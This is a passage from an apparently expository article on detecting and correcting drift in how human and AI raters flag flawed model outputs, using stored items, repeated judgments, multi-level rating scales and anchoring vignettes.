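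The developer can then correct the results for new outputs. Suppose raters flagged 30% of new outputs in January and 35% in June. Moving the June threshold back up by 0.40 lowers the June figure to 22%, so the model has improved, not declined as the raw figures suggest. This assumes that the new outputs vary in severity as much as the stored ones. If they vary only half as much, the same shift equals 0.80 standard deviations of the new outputs' severity, and the corrected figure is 12%.

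A small stored set gives only a rough estimate. With 100 outputs and independent judgments in the two months, the standard error is about 0.18, so the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.76. With 1,000 outputs, it is about 0.06. Having the same rater judge the same outputs twice can reduce the error, but the rater may remember an output and repeat the earlier answer, which would hide the drift. A developer can avoid this repetition by splitting a large pool at random and using a different half each month.

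The calculation also assumes that sensitivity has not changed. To check this, the developer needs to know which stored outputs are flawed. The table shows two ways in which a rater whose sensitivity was initially 1 might have changed by June.

| Rater | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | All flagged, if 70% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 69% | 31% | 58% |
| June, threshold lower by 0.5 | 84% | 50% | 74% |
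| June, sensitivity up from 1 to 2 | 84% | 16% | 64% |

In the last row, the overall flag rate rises although the threshold is still midway between flawed and sound outputs. A developer who saw only the overall rate would mistake the rater's improvement for drift, but the separate rates for flawed and sound outputs distinguish the two.

### Timing the repeats, and checking AI raters

To check whether labels are stable in a given period, a developer needs raters to judge stored items during that period. Two of the people in Zamaraeva's study labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate, guided only by their own reaction. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers. One person gave the same label to 61 of their 80 repeated items and the other to 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying".

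Yet the second person found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with a flat rate within each batch. Some of the increase may be due to different items. The repeats could not have revealed a change between the two days, because each repeated item appeared twice in the same batch. There were also few of them. When raters flag about 8% of items, 80 repeats can leave a standard error of almost 0.3, about as large as the apparent shift.

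The first person found the phrase increasingly annoying as the work went on, but their overall rate did not rise steadily. Asking raters whether they have become stricter is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether they have.

Stored outputs can also reveal changes in AI raters. A model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt has no memory of earlier outputs if it judges each one in a separate conversation. The threshold can still change when the developer retrains the model, edits its prompt or replaces it.

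A single correction may not be enough after the rating model is replaced. Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rate how much more favorably an author presented X than Y. The two models ordered the passages similarly. But Claude's average was 0.36 points lower than GPT-6-sol's for first drafts by GPT-6-sol, while it was 0.05 points higher for first drafts by Claude models. A developer who switched raters and applied the same correction to every score would misjudge one group or the other. The stored set should therefore include outputs from every source the developer wants to compare.

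### Whether ratings make drift easier to correct

A finer scale does not prevent drift. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, people answered on a six-point scale, and even professional ID checkers accepted more fake IDs when fakes were rare.

Ratings make drift easier to measure than yes-or-no labels do. A yes-or-no label has one threshold. If raters instead score the severity of stored outputs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (terrible), the scale has four boundaries, and each can move separately.

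| Score | January | June | Fall in the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| 3 or more | 50% | 69% | 0.5 |
| 4 or more | 16% | 31% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2% | 2% | 0 |

The middle of the scale has moved while the ends have stayed still, as range-frequency theory would predict. A team that had recorded only whether each output scored 3 or more would also find a shift of 0.5, but might wrongly apply it to the worst outputs. Ratings also show movement among outputs far from the pass mark, where a label would stay the same. However, using ratings requires enough stored outputs at every level to estimate four boundaries.

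Survey researchers use ratings in a similar way to compare people who understand a scale differently. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people in different situations. Respondents rate these people as well as themselves. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the vignette ratings reveal differences in how respondents use the scale. When King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, the Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher. The order reversed once the researchers adjusted for the vignette ratings.

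A developer could write two vignettes, one of a mildly condescending answer and one of a very condescending answer, and have raters score both in every session. Suppose a rater scores the vignettes 2 and 4 and gives a new answer a 3. In a later session, the rater scores the vignettes 3 and 5 and gives the same answer a 4. The answer's score has changed, but it is still between the scores of the two vignettes. If the rater could only choose "acceptable" or "flawed", the answer would get the same label as one of the vignettes, and the label wouldn't show whether the answer was better or worse than that vignette.

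Unlike hidden stored items, vignettes can provide a separate correction for each rater in each session. But they work only if each rater applies the same scale to the vignettes as to the real outputs, and if different raters understand each vignette in the same way. The first condition may fail if the vignettes are obviously tests. The coders who marked 42 and 40 straw men would probably not meet the second, because they disagreed about the category itself.

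Many flaws have no external standard. If raters call 30% of stored answers condescending in January and 45% of the same answers in June, a developer can tell that the threshold has moved, but not whether the January raters were too lenient or the June raters too strict. The developer can choose the January standard by convention and report later results against it. It is easier to preserve that standard by saving labels on particular answers than by relying on the panel to remember what it meant by "condescending". New raters can then learn the standard by judging those answers with feedback, although their thresholds will also depend on the share of condescending answers in the training set.
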